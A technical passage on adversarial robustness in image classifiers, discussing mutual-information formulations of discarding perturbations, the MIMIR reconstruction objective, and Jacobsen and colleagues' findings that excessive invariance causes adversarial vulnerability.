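Even if x and δ were independent, the information z carries about x + δ could differ from the sum of what it carries about each. For example, if x and δ are independent fair bits and z indicates whether their sum is odd, then z carries 0.69 nats about x + δ but none about x alone or δ alone.

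When δ is a fixed function of x, the goal is impossible if taken literally, because an encoder that keeps everything about x also keeps everything about δ. If z determines x, anyone who knows the model can rerun the attack and compute δ. In this case I(x+δ;z) equals I(x;z), as in the label-swapping example, so the penalty pushes down the same quantity that reconstruction is supposed to raise.

A conditional version comes closer to what the researchers want. Let a coin flip C decide whether the encoder receives the clean image X or the attacked one, and require I(C;Z|X) = 0, where Z is the representation. Someone who knows the clean image then can't tell from the representation whether an attack took place. A deterministic encoder meets this condition only if it maps both images to the same vector.

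That condition is invariance, and it is too strict as a training target. If the two vectors differ by one part in a million for every image, I(C;Z|X) is already at its maximum of 0.69 nats, even though the difference might never affect a classifier's output. Adding noise of a fixed size to the representation solves this by making vectors hard to tell apart when the distance between them is small compared with the noise. But the measure then depends on how far the vector moves relative to the noise.

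MIMIR's reconstruction error already measures distance. A trace of δ increases this error if it shifts the reconstructed image, but not if the decoder can ignore it. So "keep x and discard δ" reasonably describes this part of the training, even though the mutual information formula doesn't justify that description.

### Excessive invariance

Discarding too much information creates a different weakness. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies changes that alter what an image shows but not the network's output. In one of these invariance-based adversarial examples, a picture of a cat becomes a picture of a dog and the network still outputs "cat".

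The researchers built an invertible classifier to find such examples. On ImageNet, it classifies using only its first 1,000 output coordinates, the logits. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining coordinates of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. A gradient-based search found approximate matches of the same kind for an ordinary ResNet-152.

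Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards only information about the label. Suppose texture and shape each determine a ten-way label on the training images. An encoder that uses texture alone already has all 2.30 nats of label information, so adding shape can't improve the label term. The bottleneck makes this worse by penalising any extra information that shape would bring. It also doesn't favour shape over texture, even if texture is much easier to attack.

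To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored coordinates, and train the network to make that classifier fail. All label information should then move into the logits. But the second classifier's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the label information in those coordinates, so it may fail because the information is hard to extract rather than absent. Their guarantee also assumes that an attack doesn't add label information to the ignored coordinates, which an attacker who knows the label could do.

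These images differ greatly from the originals, but the problem also occurs within the usual limits on perturbations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports invariance-based examples within these limits, and finds that classifiers trained to be robust there are more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers. Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within the limits changes the true label. When one does, the training teaches the network to ignore that change.
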